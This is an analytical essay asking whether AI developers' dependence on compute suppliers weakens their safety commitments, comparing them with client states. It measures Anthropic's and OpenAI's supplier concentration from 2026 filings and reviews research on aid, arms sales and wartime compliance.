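# Do AI developers' compute suppliers weaken their safety commitments? A test against the record of client states

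## What is being compared, and how to judge a case

A client state relies on a stronger state, its patron, for something it cannot easily replace, usually military protection or money. In return, the patron gets a say in the client's policy. Rome kept client kingdoms along its borders. During the Cold War, the client networks of the United States and the Soviet Union covered more than fifty countries, according to *The Patron States and the Client States in International Politics* (Pashkov, 2026).

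AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, seem to be in a similar position to client states. They train and run their models on chips and data centres that belong to a few larger companies, several of which also own shares in them and sell rival models. Both developers have made public promises about safety. The worry is that a company that cannot do without its supplier will drop those promises once the supplier finds them inconvenient. The big supply contracts are only a few years old, so there are few AI cases to study, but states have faced the same situation many times.

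### Client states and patrons

*Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations*, by Savage, begins with a clear example, Georgia in the early 1990s. A coalition of warlords and militia leaders had just put Eduard Shevardnadze in power. Supporters of the ousted president were in revolt, and Russian-backed separatists had beaten Georgian forces in the regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia offered to help put down the revolt. In return, it wanted to station troops in Georgia, bring the country into the Commonwealth of Independent States (the association of former Soviet republics) and have more control over its government. Shevardnadze accepted and stayed in office, but Russia kept supporting the separatists.

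Most scholars define patron-client relationships by four traits, according to *No longer what you used to be* (Caspersen and Gueudet, 2024). Each side gives the other something (reciprocity), but the client needs the exchange far more than the patron does (asymmetry). The client gives up some freedom of action because it expects to gain in return (compliance), and the two develop a kind of loyalty over time (affectivity).

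An ordinary alliance mostly concerns attack from outside. Sylvan and Majeski (2003), in *An Agent-Based Model of the Acquisition of U.S. Client States*, argue that a patron also oversees its client's internal affairs, and that the client consents to this, however reluctantly. Many states are both allies and clients of the same power. A colony has lost its legal independence, while a client keeps its own government and can refuse its patron if it is willing to accept the consequences. A client can become a colony. Savage notes that European powers first worked through local rulers in nineteenth-century Egypt, and that Britain imposed colonial rule after that arrangement met resistance and broke down. The client is the closer match for a company with its own board and policies.

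Scholars disagree about how broadly to define client states. Sylvan and Majeski counted at least 60 American clients in 2003, including Britain, France, Canada and formally neutral Sweden. Their criterion is oversight, but a state can accept a good deal of oversight without relying on the patron for anything vital. The comparison with companies needs a narrower definition, so here a client is a state or company that relies on a stronger party for something it cannot easily replace. The patron is the stronger party, which supplies that thing and could withhold it. The client's dependence is what it would lose if the supply stopped, even after turning to the best alternatives.

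A patron does not fully control its client. Sylvan and Majeski describe clients as often "obstreperous" and able to manipulate the patron for their own ends, and Pashkov also finds that they often act against the patron's will. Showing that a developer is a client therefore shows only that its supplier might have leverage over it.

### Compute and the companies that supply it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which process huge amounts of data for weeks or months. Once the model is on sale, every answer it gives a customer also uses chip time.

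The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, used it to report a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, took a higher figure from the same filing, $9.7 billion for research alone. Downing's total is probably the better one, because it fits the calculation by Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, that compute and infrastructure took 55 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in those months. Research takes the larger share in both accounts.

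That split matters for dependence because a developer that lost its compute could neither serve its customers nor build the next model to win them back. Anthropic told investors that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has begun to set up its own data centres, but partners will still provide the sites and the power, and Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD design the chips it runs on.

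A compute supplier is a company that sells or rents compute to a developer. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, SpaceX. Anthropic has signed minimum-spend commitments with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, meaning it owes them agreed sums whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner's figures, these commitments total about $269 billion, under contracts that end between 2033 and 2036.

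Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, but they also own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini highlights Anthropic's warnings that these suppliers could put their own need for compute first and could "gain insight" into how its business runs. Such insight would be a weak form of the oversight that Sylvan and Majeski treat as the mark of a patron. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, is also a rival. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX rents Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month, after it had technical trouble using the site for its own work.

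The suppliers mostly lack votes. Anthropic created a class of non-voting shares, held primarily by "strategic business partners". A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. A supplier that wanted a different safety policy would therefore have to use persuasion, its supply of compute, or money it has promised but not yet paid. Zinner puts the promised money at up to $20 billion from Google and up to $15 billion from Amazon, both with conditions attached.

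### Safety commitments

Anthropic tells prospective shareholders in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Developers who believe something like this have tried to bind themselves in advance with safety commitments. A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test, restrict, delay or withhold a model, or to refuse certain uses of it.

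Anthropic has made promises of several kinds:

- **To test.** It has said it will accept embedded evaluators, people who examine its models from within the company, whether or not its rivals do. This is how Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the document, understands its position.
- **To delay.** In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic undertook to pause training or hold back a new model if its safety measures had not kept up with the model's abilities.
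- **To refuse a use.** In a dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026, it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Whether a developer has broken a promise depends on the promise's exact wording. The embedded evaluators are one of a set of proposals called "Pacing the Frontier", and on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will carry out the rest only if the whole industry does. If the industry does not, Anthropic breaks no promise by carrying on as before. But a developer that once promised something outright and now promises it only if others do too has weakened its commitment, even though the new text may be longer and more detailed. Erosion includes weakening a commitment in this way, ignoring it while keeping the text, and dropping it altogether.

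### Five questions for each case

Suppose a developer has weakened a commitment and also has a powerful supplier. It is tempting to connect the two. To find out whether the connection is real, put five questions to the case:

1. Did the client depend on this patron at the time?
2. Did the patron want something that conflicted with the commitment?
3. Did the patron press for it, bypass the client, or stay silent?
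4. Did the commitment change, in text or in practice?
5. Would it have changed anyway?

**Dependence at the time.** Dependence can shift within months. Under the contracts that Zinner describes, neither Anthropic nor SpaceX can cancel before early 2027, and after that either can leave on 90 days' notice. The same demand from SpaceX would therefore carry a different threat in April 2027 than in November 2026. Dependence alone also doesn't explain whether the weaker side gives in. Savage points out that Georgian leaders have submitted to Russia at some times and resisted at others, although Russia has always been vastly stronger. Russia's greater strength therefore can't by itself explain why their response changed.

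**A conflicting wish.** Caspersen and Gueudet take up the political scientist David Lake's argument that a patron's control shows only when the client tests it. Years of smooth relations between a developer and its supplier are therefore weak evidence either way, because the two may have wanted the same things. It is also easy to assume a conflict that isn't there. A delay to a new Claude model would mean less use of Amazon's data centres, but Anthropic owes Amazon its minimum "regardless of actual usage", so Amazon's income from compute is partly protected. Amazon might still mind the delay as a shareholder or as a buyer of the models, but that would need separate evidence.

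**What the patron did.** Open pressure is a demand backed by a stated or understood threat to restrict supply. A patron can also bypass the client. In 1995 Serbia negotiated the Dayton peace agreement, which put the Bosnian Serb entity, Republika Srpska, back into Bosnia-Herzegovina against the wishes of the entity's leaders. The leaders had not given way, because they no longer controlled the decision. A supplier with the right to sell a developer's model could similarly release it before the developer had finished its checks. A patron's silence is the hardest case to interpret, because clients sometimes adjust their policy before anyone asks. It can count towards erosion only if separate evidence, such as an internal message, shows that the developer acted with the supplier's wishes in mind.

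**Text and practice.** Pashkov cites work by the political scientist D. J. Kim on Australia, Japan and South Korea, which often stall or sabotage the practical steps when American demands run against their interests. What those governments do can differ greatly from what they say. A developer can likewise leave its published policy unchanged while quietly cutting the time it allows for testing, so comparing documents will miss some erosion. It will also raise false alarms when a company rewrites a policy without changing what it does.

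**What would have happened anyway.** This is the hardest of the five, because AI developers have many other reasons to loosen a promise. The most obvious is competition. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and that pressure would exist even if Anthropic owned every chip it used. Debt is another reason. In a passage that Kahn quotes, Anthropic wrote of its compute contracts, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". A developer that hurries a release to pay such bills is under pressure because of what it owes its suppliers, but no supplier has asked it for anything, and a bank loan of the same size would have had much the same effect. Such a case counts as a change for another reason, with the debt named as the reason. Some readers will find this too generous to the suppliers, but the alternative is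 to blame them for every commercial decision a developer makes.

We can't observe what a developer would have done without its supplier, so we have to judge from indirect signs whether the supplier caused it to weaken a safety commitment. We can check whether developers with other suppliers made the same change around the same time, whether the developer had announced the change before the supplier took an interest, and whether it restored the commitment when it found another source of compute.

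A case counts as erosion by dependence only if all five answers point that way, because each of them removes a different innocent explanation. If the developer could easily have gone elsewhere, it gave way for some reason other than dependence. If the supplier wanted nothing that conflicted with the promise, the developer had nobody to give way to. And if the change was coming regardless, the supplier's pressure made no difference, however crude it was. The possible verdicts are these:

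| Verdict | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Erosion by dependence | A dependent developer weakened a commitment to suit its supplier, under pressure or in anticipation of it, and would not have done so otherwise |
| Refused | The supplier pressed, and the commitment held in text and in practice |
| Bypassed | The supplier got what it wanted without the developer's agreement |
| Changed for another reason | The commitment weakened, but the developer did not depend on this supplier, or the supplier wanted no such thing, or the change would have come anyway |

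A test this strict will miss some real cases. Sylvan and Majeski had the same problem with states. They believed that only the cables between an embassy and its capital can establish who is a client, but for their own list they had to rely mainly on treaties, base agreements and published documents. The corporate equivalent of those cables is private email, which outsiders rarely see unless a lawsuit or a leak reveals it. If the evidence doesn't answer all five questions, the case gets no verdict and counts neither for nor against the suppliers.

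## How to measure a developer's dependence on its suppliers

The first question of the test is whether a client depended on its patron at a given time, which can partly be measured. Scholars already had methods for measuring dependence between states and between people, and these apply fairly well to companies. Most of the figures come from the documents that Anthropic published in the autumn of 2026, before it sold shares to the public.

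### The cost of a break

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) separates two ways that trade gives a country power. Trade strengthens the country directly by bringing in things it needs, such as oil for its army. It also gives the country influence over its trading partners, because the country could stop trading with them, even if it never does. That influence depends on how much an interruption would hurt the partner. According to Hirschman, the harm depends on what the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to find other buyers and sellers, and how much pressure the people who earn their living from the trade would put on their own government.

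Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than two percent of Germany's. If trade between them had stopped, both countries would have lost the same volume of trade, but the loss would have wrecked Bulgaria's economy and barely affected Germany's. A small country is therefore safer if it spreads its trade over many partners, and Hirschman devised an index to measure how widely countries spread theirs.

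The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a more general rule in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party depends on another more when it badly wants what the other controls, and less when it can get the same thing elsewhere. The other party's power over it equals that dependence. Emerson's rule accounts for whether a developer could buy elsewhere, which Hirschman's index leaves out. A developer could divide its spending evenly among ten suppliers and still depend on each of them if the other nine had no chips to spare.

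Emerson also described how the weaker party can reduce the imbalance. It can want the resource less, find other sources, join forces with others in its position, or make itself more valuable to the stronger party. AI developers have shown no sign of wanting less compute, but they have worked hard to find other sources and have become very valuable to their suppliers.

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity, the harm a disruption does before those affected have had a chance to respond, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after they have adjusted. Their example is two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil. The two are equally sensitive to a price rise, but if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't, the second is far more vulnerable.

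Dependence, defined as what the client would lose after turning to the best alternatives, is what Keohane and Nye call vulnerability. But sensitivity, the loss a client suffers before it can adjust, also matters for an AI developer, because the developer may not survive the adjustment. If replacing a large data centre takes a year and rivals release new models every few months, a developer could lose many of its customers before the replacement is ready.

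### Counting Anthropic's suppliers

To calculate the concentration index, take each supplier's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of suppliers. With four equal suppliers, H is 0.25 and the effective number is four. If one supplier provides 90 percent and another 10 percent, H is 0.82 and the effective number is only 1.2, because the small supplier would be little help if the large one stopped. (Hirschman himself took the square root of the sum. Competition authorities use the plain sum, usually under the name Herfindahl–Hirschman index.)

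Sean (2026), in the newsletter report *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the minimum sums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the amended prospectus of 2 November. Google's minimum had risen by almost $7 billion since the first filing a week earlier, bringing the total for the three from $269 billion to $276.2 billion. The figure for SpaceX is from Zinner.

| Supplier | Contract sum | Share | Share squared |
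| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | 0.306 | 0.093 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 0.304 | 0.092 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | 0.277 | 0.077 |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 0.113 | 0.013 |
| Total | $396.7 billion | 1.000 | 0.275 |

One divided by 0.275 is about 3.6, so Anthropic has roughly 3.6 effective suppliers. OpenAI had one while Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was its exclusive provider. Anthropic in 2026 is almost certainly less exposed to any single supplier than OpenAI was then, but the exact figure of 3.6 is much less certain.

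### How far to trust the figure

The SpaceX sum is a maximum, and either side can cancel the deal during 2027, whereas the three cloud sums are minimums. Without SpaceX, the effective number of suppliers falls to 2.6.

The contracts also run for very different lengths of time. Sean spreads the cloud minimums evenly over their terms and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all its capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Zinner. On yearly rates, SpaceX's share is just over half and the effective number of suppliers is 2.8. SpaceX's monthly charge will be almost as much as Anthropic spent per month on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $3.3 billion, or $9.9 billion for the quarter.

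The calculation also leaves out some contracts. The 2 November amendment put Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports the same figure. By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The four contracts in the table add up to less than half of that, even with the SpaceX contract counted at its ceiling.

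The largest omitted commitment to a named supplier is $161.2 billion in equipment leases from the chip company Broadcom, which Rijo (2026) lists alongside the cloud deals in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Counting Broadcom as a fifth supplier raises the effective number of suppliers to 4.5. But Broadcom helps make Google's TPU chips, and Anthropic announced its deal for five gigawatts of TPU capacity as one with "Google and Broadcom". If the leased equipment is mostly TPUs, which seems likely, Google might be able to interfere with both contracts. Treating the two companies as one supplier gives an effective number of 2.9. The total also excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, some of it to Google.

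Finally, much of the capacity may not exist yet. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts, notes that about $451 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion is for leases that had not started by the end of September. Delivery can also be late. Sean reports that Microsoft warned investors in late October of delays to some of the chip capacity it rents from others. A contract that ends in 2033 shows which supplier Anthropic plans to rely on, but not which suppliers could hurt it this month. Measuring that requires each supplier's share of the chips now running, which can't be worked out from contract sums.

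Depending on these choices, the effective number of suppliers is anywhere from 2.6 to 4.5. No reasonable choice brings it close to one.

Anthropic comes close to having a single supplier further up the supply chain. The four companies that design its chips all rely mainly on TSMC of Taiwan to make the most advanced ones, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them. TSMC is unlikely to act as a patron towards any one developer, because it has no obvious interest in how long Anthropic tests a model and also makes the chips that Anthropic's rivals use. But this bottleneck makes every developer's alternatives worse. A developer that fell out with Amazon would have to look for chips in a market where its competitors had already booked most of the supply.

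### Leaving a supplier and replacing it

Anthropic can end the three cloud contracts only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. Kahn points out that Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like.

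These terms give Anthropic some protection against a threat to cut off compute it has contracted for. If Amazon did this and refused to restore the supply, it would presumably be in material breach, and Anthropic could then stop paying and spend the rest of its $110 billion elsewhere. Pressure that stays within the contract is harder to resist. A supplier could offer its newest chips to another customer first, or delay an expansion, and Anthropic would still owe the minimum. Open pressure from a cloud company is therefore more likely to concern future capacity than capacity already under contract.

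Anthropic says in its prospectus that it manages its different chips "as a single, fungible pool", which would mean it can move work between suppliers fairly easily. If so, its vulnerability is well below its sensitivity. But Anthropic was describing itself to investors, and its work is probably not spread evenly across suppliers. When it announced its latest private funding round, it still called Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Serving customers from a different chip is also likely to be easier than moving a half-finished training run.

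The third quarter of 2026 offers a rough test. Anthropic needed more compute than it had planned for and bought about $5 billion of it on short-term contracts, which is more than the average quarterly minimum it owes any one of the three cloud companies. According to Rijo, this purchase turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third. So a developer with enough money can find a great deal of compute at short notice.

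Much of the $5 billion was probably rent for Colossus 1, though, at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic can't count on a rival having a spare data centre next time. It was also adding capacity while its other suppliers kept supplying it as normal, which is easier than replacing one of them during a dispute.

The cloud companies also control part of Anthropic's access to its customers. Many businesses buy Claude through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, take a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), these sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025, and were at 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Losing Amazon would mean losing both compute and a sales channel. The concentration index counts only what Anthropic buys, so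 it does not measure the loss of the sales channel.

### Shares, promised money and contractual rights

A supplier can also own part of the developer. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7 percent of its stock after the public offering and Google 13.7 percent, assuming a price of $74 a share. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the actual price was $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Google planned to spend a fixed sum of about $10 billion on shares in a separate private placement alongside the offering, so the higher price would get it slightly fewer shares and reduce its projected stake by a small fraction of a percentage point.

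The financing agreements cap Amazon's ownership of Anthropic at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each company can waive its own cap. Amazon's projected ownership is above its cap, so Amazon may have waived it, or the two percentages may be calculated on different bases. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the shares carry almost no votes. Microsoft and Nvidia have smaller investments in Anthropic, of up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is much larger, at roughly 27 percent after the October 2025 restructuring, according to a company statement reposted by invest24.

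Non-voting shares give a supplier little leverage once it has paid for them. It could sell them, which might embarrass the developer and lower its share price, but it can't take the money back. Money it has promised but not yet paid gives it more leverage. Google had promised up to $20 billion more, but buying shares alongside the offering reduces that sum by up to $10 billion. The rest depends on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in certain compute agreements. Amazon will pay its $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute capacity. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). New notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period".

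A few years ago, conditions like these could have decided whether Anthropic survived. They matter much less now. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, against about $70 billion of commitments due over the next year. Its public offering should have raised about $66 billion more before fees, if it sold as many shares as planned. Anthropic could still pay its bills if Google and Amazon withheld everything they have promised but not yet paid, which is at most $35 billion and probably nearer $25 billion. It's hard to tell how close they are to being entitled to withhold it, because Anthropic redacted Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity steps in the published contracts. As of late 2026, a supplier's leverage comes mainly from the chips it provides.

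Contracts can also give a supplier a direct say in a developer's decisions. The best evidence is a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. It covered OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The Commission had ordered all five companies to provide information, so its staff saw contract terms that outsiders normally don't.

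Staff found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, consultation rights, some control rights and some exclusivity, along with shares of the developers' revenue. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The cloud companies could also see sensitive technical and business information. Staff warned that such deals could make it contractually and technically harder for a developer to switch suppliers.

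A right to be consulted resembles the oversight that Sylvan and Majeski look for in a patron, and it gives a supplier a regular occasion to say what it wants without making threats. But the staff report doesn't show that any supplier used its rights to weaken a safety commitment. The staff were studying competition and weren't looking for this. To protect commercial secrets, the report also often omits which company held which right. The companies have since rewritten many of these agreements, so the report is better evidence about cases from before 2025 than about contracts in 2026.

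### OpenAI's contracts today

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its dependence on suppliers is harder to measure. AIStockWire used suppliers' filings and company announcements to count $730.4 billion of signed contracts by November 2026. Oracle has about $300 billion of this and Microsoft has $250 billion. Amazon has $138 billion, which is AIStockWire's combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic minus Anthropic's $110 billion. Two smaller companies, CoreWeave and Cerebras, have $42.4 billion between them.

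The same calculation gives OpenAI about 3.1 effective suppliers. By this measure, it has gone from relying completely on Microsoft to a spread similar to Anthropic's. But contracts of this size pay for data centres that take years to build, so OpenAI probably still relies on Microsoft more than its 34 percent share suggests.

OpenAI's terms are also much less clear. None of the documents behind AIStockWire's list shows whether OpenAI could cancel its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which make up $688 billion of the total. Anthropic looks more tightly bound than OpenAI partly because it has had to publish its contracts.

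### What the suppliers would lose

A patron's threat to cut off a client is less believable if the cutoff would also hurt the patron. The patron's dependence on the client is called reverse dependence, and Emerson defines the stronger party's advantage as the difference between the two dependences. Bulgaria was vulnerable to Germany because Germany would have lost so little by cutting it off.

One way to measure it is to compare what Anthropic has agreed to pay each supplier per year with that supplier's whole revenue. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, did this using the companies' own filings:

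| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

By this measure, Amazon's position looks a lot like Germany's in 1938. Amazon provides more than a quarter of the compute in Anthropic's four big contracts and gets 1.5 percent of its own revenue in return.

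Anthropic accounts for a much larger share of AWS's order backlog than of Amazon's revenue. A backlog is the value of signed contracts that the supplier has yet to fulfil, and investors read it as a sign of future growth. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's $110 billion equals about 19 percent of the AWS backlog, which was roughly $578 billion at the end of September. If the backlog also includes OpenAI's $138 billion, the two developers account for about 43 percent of it. Anthropic's share of the backlog is larger partly because Amazon's revenue includes its huge retail business, and partly because the backlog counts ten years of Anthropic's payments at once.

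Microsoft's position is similar, except that its large client is OpenAI. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows its commercial backlog rising from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI signed its $250 billion commitment. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45 percent of that backlog. By the end of June, the backlog had grown to $678 billion. OpenAI's full $250 billion commitment would be 37 percent of that, though OpenAI will have used some of the commitment by then.

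Oracle is more exposed than either. An earlier piece in the same series by Cape Fear Advisors put the AI developers' commitments to Oracle at 9.9 times a year's revenue. That figure compares contracts lasting many years with a single year's sales, so it can't go in the table above. The same piece describes how shares fell on 8 October 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearer $50 billion than the $70 billion previously circulating. CoreWeave fell 8 percent that day, Oracle 6 percent, Broadcom and AMD 5 percent and Nvidia 3 percent. Other news may have played a part, but investors seem to think these companies would suffer if OpenAI did.

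The figures for chip designers are less complete. Broadcom, at 39 percent, is the clearest case of a chip company that relies on one developer. Nvidia sells mostly to cloud companies, which rent out its chips. Rijo estimates that up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals run on Nvidia hardware, but that sum includes buildings, power and the provider's profit, so it doesn't show what share of Nvidia's chip sales comes from Anthropic.

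Ownership adds to reverse dependence, in Amazon's case a great deal. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. A dispute that crippled Anthropic would cost Amazon far more as a shareholder than as a supplier. The comparison with Germany and Bulgaria in 1938 fails here, because Germany had no equivalent of Amazon's one-seventh stake.

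A supplier's large stake in a developer makes a threat to cut off compute less believable, but it also gives the supplier a stronger reason to care what the developer does. A company with $238.7 billion that depends on Anthropic's share price might well object if Anthropic held back a profitable model, even if the company's income from compute was safe. High reverse dependence should therefore make outright threats rarer and quiet persuasion more common.

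These percentages also leave out what the supplier could do if the developer left. SpaceX gets the equivalent of 63 percent of its revenue from Anthropic, but without Anthropic it could rent the chips to another developer or use them for Grok. Microsoft already sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI alongside its own, as it told investors in July 2026, so it could steer customers from one to another. While compute is scarce, a supplier that loses a tenant will probably find a new one within months, so it would lose much less than that tenant's share of its revenue. If the data centres now under construction ever pushed supply above demand, Anthropic and OpenAI would have much more power over their suppliers, even if every contract stayed the same.

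## How often client states gave way: studies of many cases

A patron that could badly hurt its client doesn't always get its way. Economists and political scientists have tried to find out how often it does, some by examining hundreds or thousands of cases. Their results are hard to compare because the patrons wanted very different things. A government loses little by voting with its patron at the United Nations, but giving up nuclear weapons may leave it exposed to its enemies.

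### Votes at the United Nations

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise wars. Five countries sit on it permanently, and ten others serve two-year terms, after which they have to leave. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses this turnover to look for vote buying. It compares the American aid each developing country received while on the council with what it received in other years, from 1946 to 2001.

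Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid to a country was 59 percent higher during its term on the UN Security Council, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. They also sorted the years by how often the *New York Times* mentioned the council. Members got essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest mentions, but nearly 170 percent more in the third with the most. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. The extra aid also began around the time of the election and mostly stopped when the term ended, so it's unlikely that members had just become better at asking for it.

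This is good evidence that the United States tried to buy votes, but it doesn't show how many it got. Kuziemko and Werker measured payments because votes are hard to interpret. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and governments rarely put a resolution to a vote unless they expect to win. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never reached a vote. The study also doesn't measure how much each country depended on American aid. It does show reverse dependence, since a small country could charge more for its vote when the United States needed that vote more.

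The General Assembly has much less power, but all UN members vote there, and often. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008), in *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?*, studied 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. They measured dependence as American aid divided by the recipient's GDP, and compliance as the share of votes on which the recipient took the same position as the United States. That share averaged only 22 percent.

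But the United States may give more aid to countries that already vote with it. To account for this, Dreher and colleagues used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which mostly give according to need. When American aid rises and falls with theirs, it probably reflects need too, so if that part of the aid is linked to voting, the aid is more likely to have influenced the votes.

They found such a link for programme aid, which is money or goods not tied to a particular project. Extra programme aid worth ten percent of a country's GDP raised that country's agreement with the United States by about 20 percentage points. Project aid, which leaves the government less freedom over spending, had no reliable effect.

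Ten percent of GDP is far more than the average country in the sample received, which was 0.22 percent of GDP in American programme aid. If the estimate is right, losing all of that aid would change fewer than one in a hundred of such a country's votes. The effect of budget support and untied grants was more than twice as large when Dreher and colleagues looked only at votes that the US State Department considered important.

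Even these modest figures are uncertain. American aid was too weakly correlated with the four other donors' aid to meet a common rule of thumb for this method, and a simpler regression gives an effect of about 6 points instead of 20 for aid worth ten percent of GDP. Dreher and colleagues list five earlier studies that found a link between aid and votes and three that didn't. In their own study, they found no comparable pattern for the other six large Western donors, so the result may reflect American policy more than aid in general.

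### Arms and foreign policy

A country that buys most of its weapons from one supplier also needs that supplier for spare parts and ammunition. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 US attempts between 1950 and 1992 to change a recipient's behaviour through arms exports, and tested sixteen factors that might explain why some succeeded.

American attempts to influence arms recipients were more likely to succeed when the United States supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms. This is some of the most direct evidence that dependence matters, because it compares more and less dependent clients in cases where the patron wanted something. Attempts were also more likely to succeed when the United States offered a promise or reward, when the recipient had a civilian government, and when the aim was to change the recipient's foreign policy. They did better in the first half of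 the Cold War, when the United States was generally more powerful.

*Bang for the Buck?*, a study of American military aid between 1990 and 2004, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared three accounts of what such aid does and, with a few exceptions, found most support for "Reverse Leverage", in which countries that receive more aid cooperate less. The Cato Institute (2023) also concluded that arms sales don't produce leverage, but its report, which is critical of American arms sales, drew on only three brief case studies.

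These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Sislin used the American share of a country's arms, which gives some indication of how easily the country could buy elsewhere. The amount of aid a country receives is a weaker indication of that, and may mainly reflect how much the United States needs its help. A country that hosts an important base or borders an enemy can receive a lot of aid and still refuse requests, because both governments know that the aid will probably continue. Sislin also asked whether particular attempts at influence worked, while *Bang for the Buck?* measured cooperation in general, including on matters where the United States may have made no demand.

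### Reforms demanded in the middle of a war

*Why Allies Rebel* (2020), by the political scientist Barbara Elias, comes closest to giving a straightforward compliance rate. It is about wars in which a foreign power sent troops to help a local government fight insurgents. These governments often depended on their patrons for money, training and supplies, and some might have fallen without that support.

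Elias went through thousands of government documents and found 460 specific requests from patrons to local governments in five wars: the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and India's intervention in Sri Lanka. The chapter *The USA in Iraq* covers requests from 2004 to 2010, and *The USA in Afghanistan* covers requests from 2001 to 2011. Elias also compared these wars with four others, including Egypt's in Yemen and Cuba's in Angola.

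The local governments fully complied with about a third of the requests from their patron, a superpower with an army in the country. They partly complied with another third and did not comply with the rest. Elias found these proportions remarkably consistent from war to war.

The reason seems to be that the United States also depended on its local partners. In *Local Partners Are Not Proxies*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Elias points out that US troops could never leave unless local politicians passed laws and local forces took over security. These partners were also hard to replace.

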